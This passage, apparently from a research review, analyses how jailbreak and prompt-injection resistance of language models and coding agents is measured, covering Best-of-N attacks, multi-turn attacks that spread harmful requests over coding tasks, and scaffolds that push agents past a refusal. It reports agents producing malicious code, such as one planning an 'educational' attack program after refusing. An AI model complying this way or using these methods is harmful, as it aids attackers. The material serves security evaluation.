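The formula can be checked against figures in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is a developer's account of its tests on a model). In one test, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface while Shade, an adaptive attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, planted injections. With extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, Shade had achieved 78.6% of the attacker's goals. The formula predicts a success rate of virtually 100% by then, and would reach 78.6%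 at about the eighth attempt.

The same gap appears in other tests in the card. All the rows below are for models with extended thinking and no safeguards.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | About 45% | 10.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, browser | 20.45% | 10 | 90% | 54.24% |
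| Opus 4.5, browser | 6.40% | 10 | 48% | 18.77% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 0.29% | 10 | 2.9% | 2.06% |

One reason is that goals differ in difficulty. The expected share of goals broken after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k* over all goals, where *pᵢ* is the rate for goal *i*. That average is never higher than what the formula gives for the mean rate, because further attempts on an easy goal add nothing once it has been broken. The computer-use percentages at 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests 14 goals. If three were impossible and the other eleven were each broken in 22.7% of attempts, the single-attempt rate would be 17.8% and the rate at 200 attempts would be 78.6%, as measured. Other mixtures of difficulty would also fit.

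Attempts can also be correlated, because Shade refines its attacks and a refinement of a bad idea may fail for the same reason as the original. But learning should make some later attempts better than the first, which would raise the measured rate and makes the shortfall more striking.

The number of attempts can decide whether a new version looks better. With one attempt, the attack success rate was 17.8% for Opus 4.6 and 28.0% for Opus 4.5, but after 200 attempts it was 78.6% for both. If there were 14 goals, each accounts for about seven percentage points, so the tie is a coarse measurement. Still, a team worried about persistent attackers would have little reason to consider Opus 4.6 an improvement.

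In the coding environments, the setting closest to a coding agent, attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate after one attempt and after 200. Sonnet 4.5 had failed on 70% of goals there under the same conditions. The percentages suggest that the test used 40 goals. With no successes in 40, the 95% confidence interval still includes an attacker success rate of nearly 9% on similar goals.

A 0% attack success rate also depends on the attacker. In the computer-use setting, an earlier version of Shade had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version, and the rate rose to 78.6% on the same model. Anthropic notes that the stronger attacker was optimised against Claude in a simplified scenario where the agent could always find the injection, so rates in real use would probably be lower.

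All these figures measure indirect injection, so they don't directly measure resistance to jailbreaks by the user. They also come from tests of older models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0% for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

### Best-of-N and the limits of extrapolation

The pattern also holds for jailbreaks. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and sent each model up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each request, stopping when one worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once. With altered copies, it complied with 41% of the requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% within 10,000. The models are now old, but the result established that an attacker with no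 skill or inside knowledge could get them to comply with most of the requests by trying repeatedly. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of a 100-try run against GPT-4o, which succeeded on half the requests, at $9.

Best-of-N helps separate the two explanations for the formula's failure. If every try had the same chance of success, a rate of 41% after 100 tries would rise to over 99% after 1,000, far above what happened. The altered copies are random and do not build on one another, so the cause must have been differences in difficulty between requests, not a chain of related failures.

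Hughes and colleagues found that a different curve fitted their data better:

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*),

where *N* is the number of tries and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two figures above imply that ten times as many tries roughly halve the left-hand side, so success keeps rising but each further gain costs far more. From the first 1,000 tries on text, the team predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions ran low for the models that turned out easiest to break.

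Later work has cast doubt on reading this curve as a law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates do not follow a clean power law. It also considers a reported speed-up at very large *N* and finds it consistent with the limited size of the datasets. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) used up to 100 draws per forbidden behaviour and found two groups: some behaviours gave way on nearly every draw, and a long tail did so rarely. Many never gave way at all. The paper's authors had hoped to extrapolate by assuming that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. That model gives

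ASR(*N*) = 1 − B(α, β + *N*) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function and α and β set the curve's shape. They had to add a separate group of behaviours with a success probability of exactly zero, and even then the curve fitted badly.

A tester who stops at 100 tries can't distinguish a behaviour that the attack will never elicit from one that it elicits once in 1,000 tries. Extrapolating to more tries depends on how many of the behaviours not yet elicited belong to each group, and the data contain little information about that. It is safer to report the attack's success rate at each number of tries tested.

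Best-of-N also shows how unreliable a single result can be. When Hughes and colleagues resent a successful prompt, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. A single retry after a model update would therefore fail about 80% of the time even if the update had changed nothing. A team that adds newly found attacks to its pipeline would need to retry such a prompt about 14 times for a 95% chance of seeing it work again.

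The team checked flagged answers by hand, which reduces the kind of judge errors that inflated Best-of-N's results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. However, they counted partial answers as successes.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, measures resistance by how long its experts have to work to find a universal jailbreak. Such an attack works across a range of malicious requests, so an attacker who finds one can keep using it. AISI also requires the jailbroken model to answer about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

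AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests for help with biological misuse, the first took ten minutes to break through a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI had nonetheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The seven-hour result was for one of the most heavily defended subjects, and it is a poor guide to the others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Companies have invested in blocking a narrow set of requests. A builder of coding agents needs the figure for malicious code and hacking, which a figure for biology doesn't provide.

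More recent results do cover hacking. In 2026, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected that further work would find similar ones.

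A criminal would probably need many more hours than AISI's testers did to find the same attack. The testers are specialists, and OpenAI has described giving them unusual access for tests of its biological safeguards, including prototypes, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its internal monitors. But once somebody publishes a jailbreak, others need only copy it, as the ten-minute result suggests. Automation may also make expert hours a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

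A model's capability is also a poor predictor of its resistance to jailbreaks. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. An agent builder who moves to a more capable model therefore can't assume it will be harder to jailbreak.

### Budget and reproducibility

One objection to adaptive testing is that the results depend as much on the attacker as on the target. For example, Hughes and colleagues broke the Circuit Breakers defence on 52% of HarmBench requests with 10,000 random variations, and Nasr's trained attacker later reached 100% on the same benchmark. Two honest laboratories could publish very different attack success rates for the same defence, and a developer could get a low rate by hiring a weak attacker.

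Repeating the test is also difficult. Nasr's team ran their search once per scenario and report high variance between runs. Results from human attackers vary even more, depending on who takes part. In the team's competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent, and 23.8% succeeded when the PromptGuard filter protected it. The filter probably did not make the agent easier to attack. The competitors, their effort and the order of their attempts could all have differed.

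Nasr and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented processors isn't secure. That is a reasonable standard for a paper claiming to have solved the problem. A company deciding whether to release an agent also needs to know how hard the attack is, because some people who would try a ten-minute attack won't try one that takes seven hours of expert work.

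The objection applies more to failed attacks than to successful ones, so adaptive tests are much better at proving that a system is weak than that it is strong. If an attacker gets working malware out of an agent and a person confirms it, the weakness exists whatever the budget was, even if the prompt works only one time in five. A success rate of 0% means only that this attacker failed within this budget, as the results from the two versions of Shade show.

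To compare successive versions of a model, a team can keep the attacker fixed, with the same program, access, number of attempts and judge, and run the test several times to measure the variance. The team will eventually have to replace an attacker that no longer succeeds at anything. When Anthropic switched to a new version of Shade, it published results from both the old and new versions so readers could separate the change in the model from the change in the test. A fixed attacker has some of the weaknesses of a fixed set of attacks, since a developer can train against it, and it may make models it was not built to attack look more resistant than they are. A team that wants to know what a determined person could do now still needs a new attacker, and the result won't be strictly comparable with the last one.

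## Experiments that compare a model with the agent built on it

An agent can refuse malicious requests more or less often than the model it runs on. To measure the difference, researchers send the same requests to the model by itself and to the agent. In most of these experiments, the agent has had the higher attack success rate (ASR). But the size of the gap varies widely, a few models have had a higher ASR by themselves than as agents, and most of the experiments can't isolate the cause of the difference.

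### Early comparisons

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) compared models in chat with models running as browser agents, which read and click through web pages for a user. Each of 100 harmful requests had a chat version and a browser version. If the chat version asked for a blackmail letter, for example, the browser version also told the agent to send it to a given address. The agent ran on OpenHands, an open-source agent program, and mostly visited imitation websites. With no jailbreak, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and attempted 74% as a browser agent. After people reworded the requests, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100, and an agent running on o1-preview attempted 63.

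The study, which later appeared at a conference as *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, covered eight models. Seven of them had a higher rate as agents than in chat. The exception appears to be Llama 3.1, whose rate fell from 23% in chat to 10% as an agent.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a long context weakens refusals. They put about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of web-page description before the chat requests, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 10%. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the gap between the chat model and the agent. The agent's instructions, tools, repeated steps or differently worded requests could still contribute to it.

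According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a model that refused every malicious task by itself failed to refuse 46.6% of them as a web agent. Their paper, *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, names three causes in the agent's design. The scaffold places the user's goal in the system prompt, has the model produce actions over several steps, and feeds it observations of the page.

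Other benchmarks test agents directly, such as AgentHarm, which gives them malicious tasks that require several steps and several tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* reports that Mistral Large 2 had a harm score of 82.2% on AgentHarm without a jailbreak. That score measures only the agent, so it doesn't show how much of the harm the agent's scaffold adds. A review of jailbreaks against agents by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) notes that AgentHarm is limited to English, relies on custom-made tools and leaves out multi-turn attacks.

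RedCode, released in 2024, was an early benchmark for coding agents. One part tests whether an agent will execute risky code, and the other tests whether it will write harmful programs. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports that agents in the RedCode experiments accepted unsafe operations more readily when the request was written in code than in plain language. It also reports that models in those experiments were more resistant alone than inside agents, a result that *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced in a larger experiment after RedCode.

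### From an empty folder to a whole project

Saha and colleagues built JAWS-Bench (Jailbreaks Across WorkSpaces) to find out how an agent's behaviour changes with the files around it. A workspace is the folder in which the agent works, and the benchmark has three kinds:

- **Empty.** The agent receives one of 182 prompts from RMCBench and has to write a malicious program from scratch. Some prompts name the malicious purpose, and the others describe the same behaviour without suspicious words.
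- **One file.** The folder contains one of 100 malicious programs with a piece missing, and the agent has to fill the gap.
- **Many files.** The folder contains one of 180 malicious projects, with the harmful logic spread over several files and the body of one function removed. A model without safety training wrote these projects. The researchers then checked them with a code analyser, with the malware service VirusTotal and by hand.

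The agent was OpenHands, running unattended for up to 100 steps. It attempted each task once.

Four judgements follow, each applied only to what passed the one before. A language model decides whether the agent complied, then whether the result is harmful. A program checks that the harmful code parses, meaning it obeys the grammar of its programming language. A separate judging agent then runs the code in an isolated container to see whether it finishes without an error. The table gives the averages as shares of all tasks in each setting.

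| Workspace | Complied | Harmful (ASR) | Harmful and parses | Harmful, parses and runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 60.5% | 57.8% | 52.3% | 27.2% |
| One file | 77.7% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Many files | 84.0% | 74.1% | 59.9% | 31.3% |

The averages for the empty workspace cover seven models, and the other averages cover six. The extra model, Llama 3 8B, was one of the most compliant. Without it, the average ASR in the empty workspace is 54.3%, so adding one file raised the average by about 17 points instead of 13.

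The increase was largest for models that had resisted best in the empty folder. GPT-4.1's ASR rose from 32% in the empty folder to 88% with one file and 91% with many. Llama 3.1 70B's ASR fell from 70% to 53% with one file and 45% with many. Saha and colleagues attribute this fall to poor coding, because the model often failed to fill the gap properly and the judge counts an unfilled gap as a refusal. A low ASR can therefore reflect weak coding ability rather than resistance to jailbreaks.

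In about half of the one-file tasks, the agent made at least one edit that failed because it couldn't find the text to replace, and only 4.3% of the tasks ended in a program that ran. In tasks with many files, the surrounding project supplied the imports and the starting point, and the share rose to 31.3%. A program counted as running if it finished without an error in a container with restricted network access, but nobody confirmed that it would do its intended damage.

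The increase can't all be attributed to the agent. In the two settings with files, the judge counted any completed gap as harmful because it completed a malicious program, even if the added lines would be innocent elsewhere. The RMCBench results showed that models without an agent also comply more often when a request comes with code, and the one-file tasks come from RMCBench's code-completion prompts. Saha and colleagues did not give the unfinished files to the models alone, so their results don't show how much the agent contributed in the two settings with files.

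Removing suspicious words from the prompt had a similar effect. In the empty workspace, the average ASR was 45% for prompts that named the malicious purpose and 71% for those that only described it. The paper reports a 3.45-fold increase for o1, based on one table's rate of 64.71% for the second type of prompt, but another table gives that rate as 26.47%. Only the lower figure is consistent with o1's overall rate, and it implies a 1.4-fold increase.

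### Seven models with and without the agent

Saha and colleagues made a direct comparison only in the empty workspace, with the prompts that name the malicious purpose.

| Model | ASR alone | ASR in OpenHands | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 11.25% | 26.25% | 2.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.00% | 72.50% | 2.07 |
| o1 | 10.00% | 18.75% | 1.88 |
| Mistral Large | 32.35% | 57.50% | 1.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.42% | 63.75% | 1.47 |
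| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.75% | 60.00% | 1.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.14% | 15.00% | 0.44 |

The paper's headline result is that an agent raises the ASR 1.6-fold. This figure is the mean of the seven ratios, so it gives great weight to models that started from a low rate, such as Qwen3. The mean ASR rose from 31.4% to 44.8%, a 1.4-fold increase, or 13 percentage points. This is a better measure of how many more attacks succeed.

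The percentages for the agents all correspond to whole numbers out of 80 prompts, but three of the percentages for the models alone do not. DeepSeek-R1's 43.42% fits 33 of 76, Mistral Large's 32.35% fits 22 of 68 or 11 of 34, and GPT-4.1's 34.14% fits 14 of 41. The paper and its appendix don't explain this. If the team dropped some answers, the model and agent percentages cover different prompts in those three cases. The mean attack success rate of the other four models rose from 27.5% alone to 44.4% as agents, so the overall increase doesn't depend on the doubtful figures.

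With one run on 80 prompts, the six-point gap for Llama 3.1 70B and the nine-point gap for o1 could be chance. The increases for Mistral Large and Llama 3 8B are too large to be chance.

Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded less often inside the agent than on the model alone, partly because of how the test ran. GPT-4.1 often stopped to ask the user a question, which a real attacker would have answered. Because nobody was there to answer, it wrote no file and the attack counted as a failure. When the team read the full records of the runs, they found that GPT-4.1 had agreed to help in about 35% of cases, almost the same as when it was tested alone.

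Results from a second scaffold support this reading. With GPT-4.1 in SWE-agent, another open-source coding agent, the same prompts produced compliance in 34% of cases and an ASR of 29%. OpenHands had the lower ASR on prompts that named the malicious purpose (15% against 29%), but SWE-agent had the lower ASR on prompts that only described it (33% against 49%). The team also tested OpenAI's Codex, but with a different model, so that comparison can't isolate the scaffold's effect.

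### How an agent overturns a refusal

Saha and colleagues read the records to find out why most models complied more often in the agent. In their example, a user asks for a program that attacks a server, and GPT-4.1 refuses. In a chat, the exchange might end there. But OpenHands, in its unattended mode, treats a refusal as an unfinished task and sends a standard message telling the model to continue in whatever way it considers suitable and not to ask a human for help. The model then plans an "educational" version of the program and creates a file. In such runs, later steps expand the first fragment into a full implementation.

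Suppose a model refuses a certain request half the time, independently on each call. If the scaffold asks up to five times and accepts the first answer that isn't a refusal, the attack succeeds in about 97% of runs (1 − 0.5⁵). If the task instead takes five such requests and any refusal ends the run, the attack succeeds in about 3% (0.5⁵). Real calls are not independent, since the model can see its earlier refusal in the context. Still, a builder can't convert the model's refusal rate into one for the agent without knowing what the scaffold does after a refusal.

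The builder can also change that behaviour. Saha and colleagues lowered compliance for most models just by adding a safety instruction to the system prompt, and they suggest designs that preserve a refusal through later planning steps.

The model on its own received only the request, while the agent also received a follow-up message telling it to continue, so the comparison doesn't establish that the agent's tools or files caused the reversals. Sending the model the same follow-up in a plain conversation would have tested whether persistence alone was enough to cause them.

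### Many turns or the agent?

The sharpest contrast so far comes from an experiment with newer models by Kumar and Maple of the Alan Turing Institute in London. Between April and June 2026, they used GitHub Copilot in a code editor with two Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) and two Google models (Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro). They paired each model with 204 harmful requests from HarmBench, AdvBench and Hammurabi's Code (a set of requests for harmful software), which made 816 pairs.

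In three baseline conditions, the user put a harmful request directly in the chat, had the agent read it from a file, or made it part of a single code edit. Each baseline produced 8 harmful completions out of 816 (about 1%), all on prompts from Hammurabi's Code. In the fourth condition, the researchers spread the request over an ordinary development task, so that the agent had to write the forbidden answer into the project. The first harmful answers came after about six exchanges, and the agent produced harmful completions for all 816 pairs.

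The researchers counted an answer as a success only if it was specific, usable and responsive to the request. Two experts judged every completion separately without knowing which model wrote it. However, all 816 completions came from the condition that worked, so the experts saw no refusals or borderline baseline answers that might have revealed a lenient judge. The 816 successes are also not independent trials. The agent answered the prompts in batches within continuing sessions, and once a session had produced its first harmful batch, the researchers repeated the same kind of request, so the result is closer to a handful of sessions, all jailbroken, than to 816 separate successes.

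None of the conditions separates the effect of many turns from the effect of the agent. All four ran inside Copilot's scaffold, and all three baselines took a single step. The study lacks a control that sends the same series of messages to the same models in an ordinary chat, without tools or files. That control could matter a great deal, because MOCHA's multi-turn prompts had a large effect on some models with no agent involved. Kumar and Maple leave to future work whether the model, the scaffold or the combination is responsible.

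In the baseline tests, direct requests to Copilot, a working coding agent, failed about 99% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that every scaffold weakens a model's refusals. Newer models may keep to their refusals better, or Copilot may not continue after a refusal as OpenHands did in its unattended mode. In either case, a team that tested the complete agent only with direct requests would have concluded that it was safe. A realistic test of the finished product also needs an attacker who keeps trying after the first message.

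### Attacks carried from the model to the agent

A tester who has jailbroken a model may want to reuse those jailbreaks on the agent. Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tried this with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. They selected 38 HarmBench requests that the model refused when asked directly. An automated attacker then rewrote each request for up to four rounds and succeeded on 15 of the 38, an ASR of 39%.

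The agent was a sales-analysis assistant made up of six cooperating agents. The researchers recorded 29 steps of a normal run, inserted each of the 15 successful prompts at each step, and looked at the model's next output. The prompts worked 57% of the time on average when they appeared as messages from the user, 42% as messages from the model itself, and 40% as the output of a tool. The success rate ranged from 13% to 87% across steps. Context length did not explain this variation, which agrees with the control in the browser study.

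The success rate on the model was 100% because the researchers kept only the prompts that had worked on it. A prompt that worked once may fail on the second try, so the fall to 57% in the agent may not be a loss in transfer. The researchers did not resend those prompts to the model alone to check. They did retest attacks found inside the agent, and these lost between 50% and 80% of their effectiveness when reinserted at the same steps. A loss of that size could account for the whole fall from 100% to 57%.

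In the other direction, Wicaksono and colleagues took 15 requests for which every attack on the model alone had failed and tried them again inside the recorded steps. The ASR averaged 46% at steps that involved a tool call and 37% at the others. They call these weaknesses "agentic-only". This is stronger evidence than the first result, because the rates roughly equal the 39% that the attacker had achieved on all 38 requests, even though these 15 were among the harder ones. But the attacker now had five rounds instead of four and could adapt its prompts to the agent's context, and the researchers didn't let it try again on the model alone. They also don't report sending the prompts found inside the agent back to the bare model, which would directly test whether those prompts work only in an agent.

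These results come from one model, set to a low level of reasoning, in an agent that analyses sales. The steps that ran Python code had an ASR of 51%, so the results may be relevant to coding agents, but the researchers did not test one.

### Testing the model at isolated moments

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, propose a test that falls between testing the model alone and testing the complete agent. At each step, the scaffold uses the model's output to build the context for the next call. The model retains nothing between calls, so everything that can influence it at a given step is in that step's context. A tester can therefore save that context, insert an attack, call the model once and score the output, without running the rest of the agent.

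They call the saved context, together with the attacker's goal and the scoring rule, a "threat snapshot". "Saved moment" is a clearer term here, because a threat snapshot is unrelated to a model snapshot. In one of their examples, a coding assistant has read a project's rule file and is about to write code. The attacker has altered the file to make the assistant add a malicious package, and the test checks whether the model does so.

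Their benchmark, b3, contains saved moments from ten applications. Each has three levels of protection: a basic system prompt, a more careful one, and a version in which the model also judges its own output. To collect attacks, the researchers turned the test into a game. Its players submitted 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded, and b3 uses the 210 that worked best across seven models. Each application has 21 attacks, and each attack runs five times against each level, so a model's score is

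V = (1/30) Σᵢ (1/21) Σₐ (1/5) Σₖ *s*ₖ(*a*, *i*),

where *s*ₖ(*a*, *i*) is the score, from 0 to 1, of attack *a* on saved moment *i* in repetition *k*. A higher V means a more vulnerable model. The whole test takes 3,150 attacked calls per model.

Bazinska and colleagues scored 34 models. Most did better with reasoning switched on, but the smallest did not. Larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones from the same family. The best and worst models were much the same at all three levels of protection but differed by kind of attack, so a builder should look at the scores for the attacks its own agent will face.

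The comparison between open and closed models is harder to interpret. The researchers ran open-weight models directly, but closed models usually come with the host's safeguards, so a filter may account for some of a closed model's apparent resistance to jailbreaks.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a model would write malware for its user. b3 tests whether an adversary can exploit an agent in its setting, which the b3 paper distinguishes from broader safety. Bypassing a content policy is only one of b3's six categories of attacker goals. The saved-moments technique would work equally well for malicious requests, but someone would have to build that test.

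Builders who reuse b3 also get weaker attacks, because the researchers withheld the strongest ones to prevent misuse and to make it harder for developers to train on the test. The public attacks score 0.18 on average, compared with 0.56 for the 210 in the full benchmark. A builder who runs the public version will therefore get a better result than the full benchmark would give.

### The case for each kind of test

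In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono and colleagues argue that a sound assessment requires attacks on the complete, working agent. Bazinska and colleagues, who developed the b3 benchmark, argue that modelling whole agents makes it harder to cover every type of threat, and that isolating the model's own weaknesses lets testers compare models properly. Yet *Mind the Gap* used the same kind of test as b3, inserting attacks at recorded steps and examining the model's next output. In those tests, attack success varied from 13% to 87% between steps. This is good evidence against testing a model only in an empty chat, but it doesn't show that testers have to run the full agent.

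Better evidence for testing full runs comes from failures that no single saved moment would have revealed in advance. Bazinska and colleagues reason that a model that is weak in a single step will also be weak over many. But Kumar and Maple found models that refused nearly every single-step request and still complied over a longer task, so resistance in a single step does not guarantee resistance over many. Bazinska and colleagues answer that testers can break a long attack into a chain of saved moments, but testers must first know the chain, and finding it usually requires running the agent.

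A context saved from the middle of a run contains the first model's own words, such as GPT-4.1's plan to write an "educational" program. If a tester gives that context to another model, the response doesn't show what the second model would have done in its own run, because it might never have made that plan.

The scaffold comparison in JAWS-Bench also supports testing with full runs. GPT-4.1 has a single score when tested without a scaffold, but its attack success rate differed by about 14 to 16 points between OpenHands and SWE-agent, and which scaffold did better depended on the prompts. A test of the model alone therefore can't help a builder choose between those scaffolds. Mia and colleagues add that an agent's final answer can be safe even when the planning, memory or tool steps before it were not, so a tester of a coding agent has to inspect the files and commands as well as the closing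 message.

The first reason to test models is that it can take far fewer model calls than testing agents. JAWS-Bench has 462 tasks of up to 100 steps each, so running every task once could take up to 46,200 model calls if each step makes one. That is almost fifteen times as many as b3 needs to run every attack five times. The number of calls is probably one reason Saha and colleagues ran each task only once, which left some of their comparisons too noisy to interpret. A model test's results can also be used for every agent built on that model, while a result for a complete agent applies only to the scaffold version, tools and permissions tested.

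Model tests also help to find the cause of a result, because everything except the model stays the same. GPT-4.1's attack success rate of 15% in OpenHands looked like good resistance until the team read the records and found unanswered questions. A builder who saw only the agent's score might have credited the model's training.

The JAWS-Bench figures give some support to using model tests to choose a model. Ranking the seven models by their ASR when tested alone and by their ASR in OpenHands gives a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. o1 had the lowest ASR when tested alone and the second lowest in the agent, only three prompts out of 80 behind GPT-4.1. A model's ASR when tested alone was therefore a reasonable guide to which models would do better in the agent, though seven models are too few to prove this. It predicted poorly how often the agent would comply. Multiplying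 each model's ASR by 1.6 would have predicted 55% for GPT-4.1, which had 15% in the agent, and 18% for Qwen3, which had 26%.

Most of the numbers on both sides come from models that their developers have since replaced. The browser study used GPT-4o and other models from the same period, the newest models in JAWS-Bench's paired table are from early 2025, and b3 covers models up to late 2025. The explanations these studies give may still hold, since current agents still build a new context at every step and some still run unattended. Kumar and Maple tested models from 2026, but only inside Copilot. Their result shows that a current coding agent can fail badly after passing a test with direct requests, but it doesn't show how much the agent added to the model's own weakness.

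## Results published by developers and outside testers before release

Agent builders assessing a current model rely mainly on the system card its developer publishes at release. In early 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic was the only AI developer publishing prompt injection success rates by type of task, number of attempts and safeguard setting. Anthropic's later cards also cover malicious requests to Claude Code, its coding agent.

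The table lists the main results for Anthropic's models from July to September 2026, with one OpenAI model for comparison. Trajectory Labs is an outside firm that Anthropic hired.

| Test | What the testers attacked | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, malicious use | Coding and computer-use agents | Malicious requests from the user | Comparable to Opus 4.8, or better |
| Opus 5.5, malicious use | Claude Code and computer-use agents, production safeguards off | Malicious requests from the user | Lowest refusal rate of the models compared |
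| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Agents in 28 scenarios | Injections, up to 15 attempts | ASR of 2.0% |
| Opus 5, Trajectory Labs | Claude Code in auto mode | 72 injections, ten runs each | No successes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Trajectory Labs | Codex in Auto-review mode | The same 72 injections, ten runs each | ASR of 5.83% |

### Malicious requests to Claude Code

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on September 22, reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. The requests were malicious, harmless or dual-use (useful to either an attacker or a defender). Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with the harmless and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often.

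Both results may have the same cause. A model that complies more readily with ambiguous requests makes fewer false refusals and accepts more malicious requests, even if it distinguishes the two as well as its predecessor did. Suppose an older model refuses 15 of 100 legitimate requests and accepts 5 of 100 malicious ones, while a newer model refuses 5 and accepts 10. The newer model makes fewer mistakes in total (15 against 20) but accepts twice as many malicious requests, which are the mistakes a jailbreak test counts. Which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how many users are malicious.

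The testers used Opus 5.5 without its cyber classifiers, which are normally active for customers. These classifiers enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, and Anthropic has given them a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms. They may stop some of the malicious requests that the model accepts, but a refusal rate measured without them can't show how many. Anthropic also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, though this doesn't rule out that testers found less serious ones.

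Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported results comparable to or better than those of Opus 4.8 across its agent tests, which included malicious use of Claude Code. Unless the card specifies otherwise, those tests used the final snapshot with "safeguards". The word seems to cover more than filters outside the weights, because Anthropic contrasts the final snapshot with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards at all. Readers would need to know whether the classifiers were running in each test before comparing the Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cards. The comparison between models within the Opus 5.5 card is more reliable evidence that the newer model refuses less.

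Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, than through the API without a system prompt, both in single questions and in longer conversations. The difference came from safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt. A developer who builds an agent on the API with a new system prompt doesn't get those instructions, so the API results are a better guide to the model the developer starts with.

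Opus 5.5 differs from Opus 5 in ways that average scores do not show. In multi-turn conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance. Surveillance is the category closest to a request for spyware, although these tests used conversations, not coding tasks. In single-turn tests, it gave harmless answers slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs, which hardly matter when choosing a model for a coding agent.

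### The 2.0% injection rate for Opus 5

Anthropic's main prompt injection benchmark for Opus 5 comes from a joint project with Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, it covers coding, tool use and graphical interfaces in 28 scenarios, and uses 1,130 attacks that work in many settings. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. With up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

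If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the single-attempt rates would imply success rates of about 3.0% and 7.2% after 15 attempts. The measured rates are lower, as they were for the older Claude models, and uneven difficulty is again a likely reason.

The 2.0% must be an average over something finer than whole scenarios, such as each scenario's chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, because a single scenario in which an attack worked would already be 3.6% of the 28. An average of 2.0% could mean a 2% chance in every scenario, or a 56% chance in one scenario and none in the other 27. If that one scenario were a coding task, a builder of coding agents would face a far greater risk than 2.0%.

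The attacks also come from an existing pool, so the benchmark is closer to a fixed test set than to the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues. A low rate is therefore weaker evidence of how well Opus 5 would resist an attacker who studies it specifically.

This benchmark replaced an older one, Agent Red Teaming, on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. The new benchmark can show further progress, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones, so a reader can't tell whether Opus 5 is safer than a model tested only on the old benchmark. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.8 on the new benchmark, which lets readers compare those two models.

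In the later card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection evaluation in the card, but notes an exception in which it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. In the safety summary of *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5 but omits the exception.

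### No success in 720 attempts

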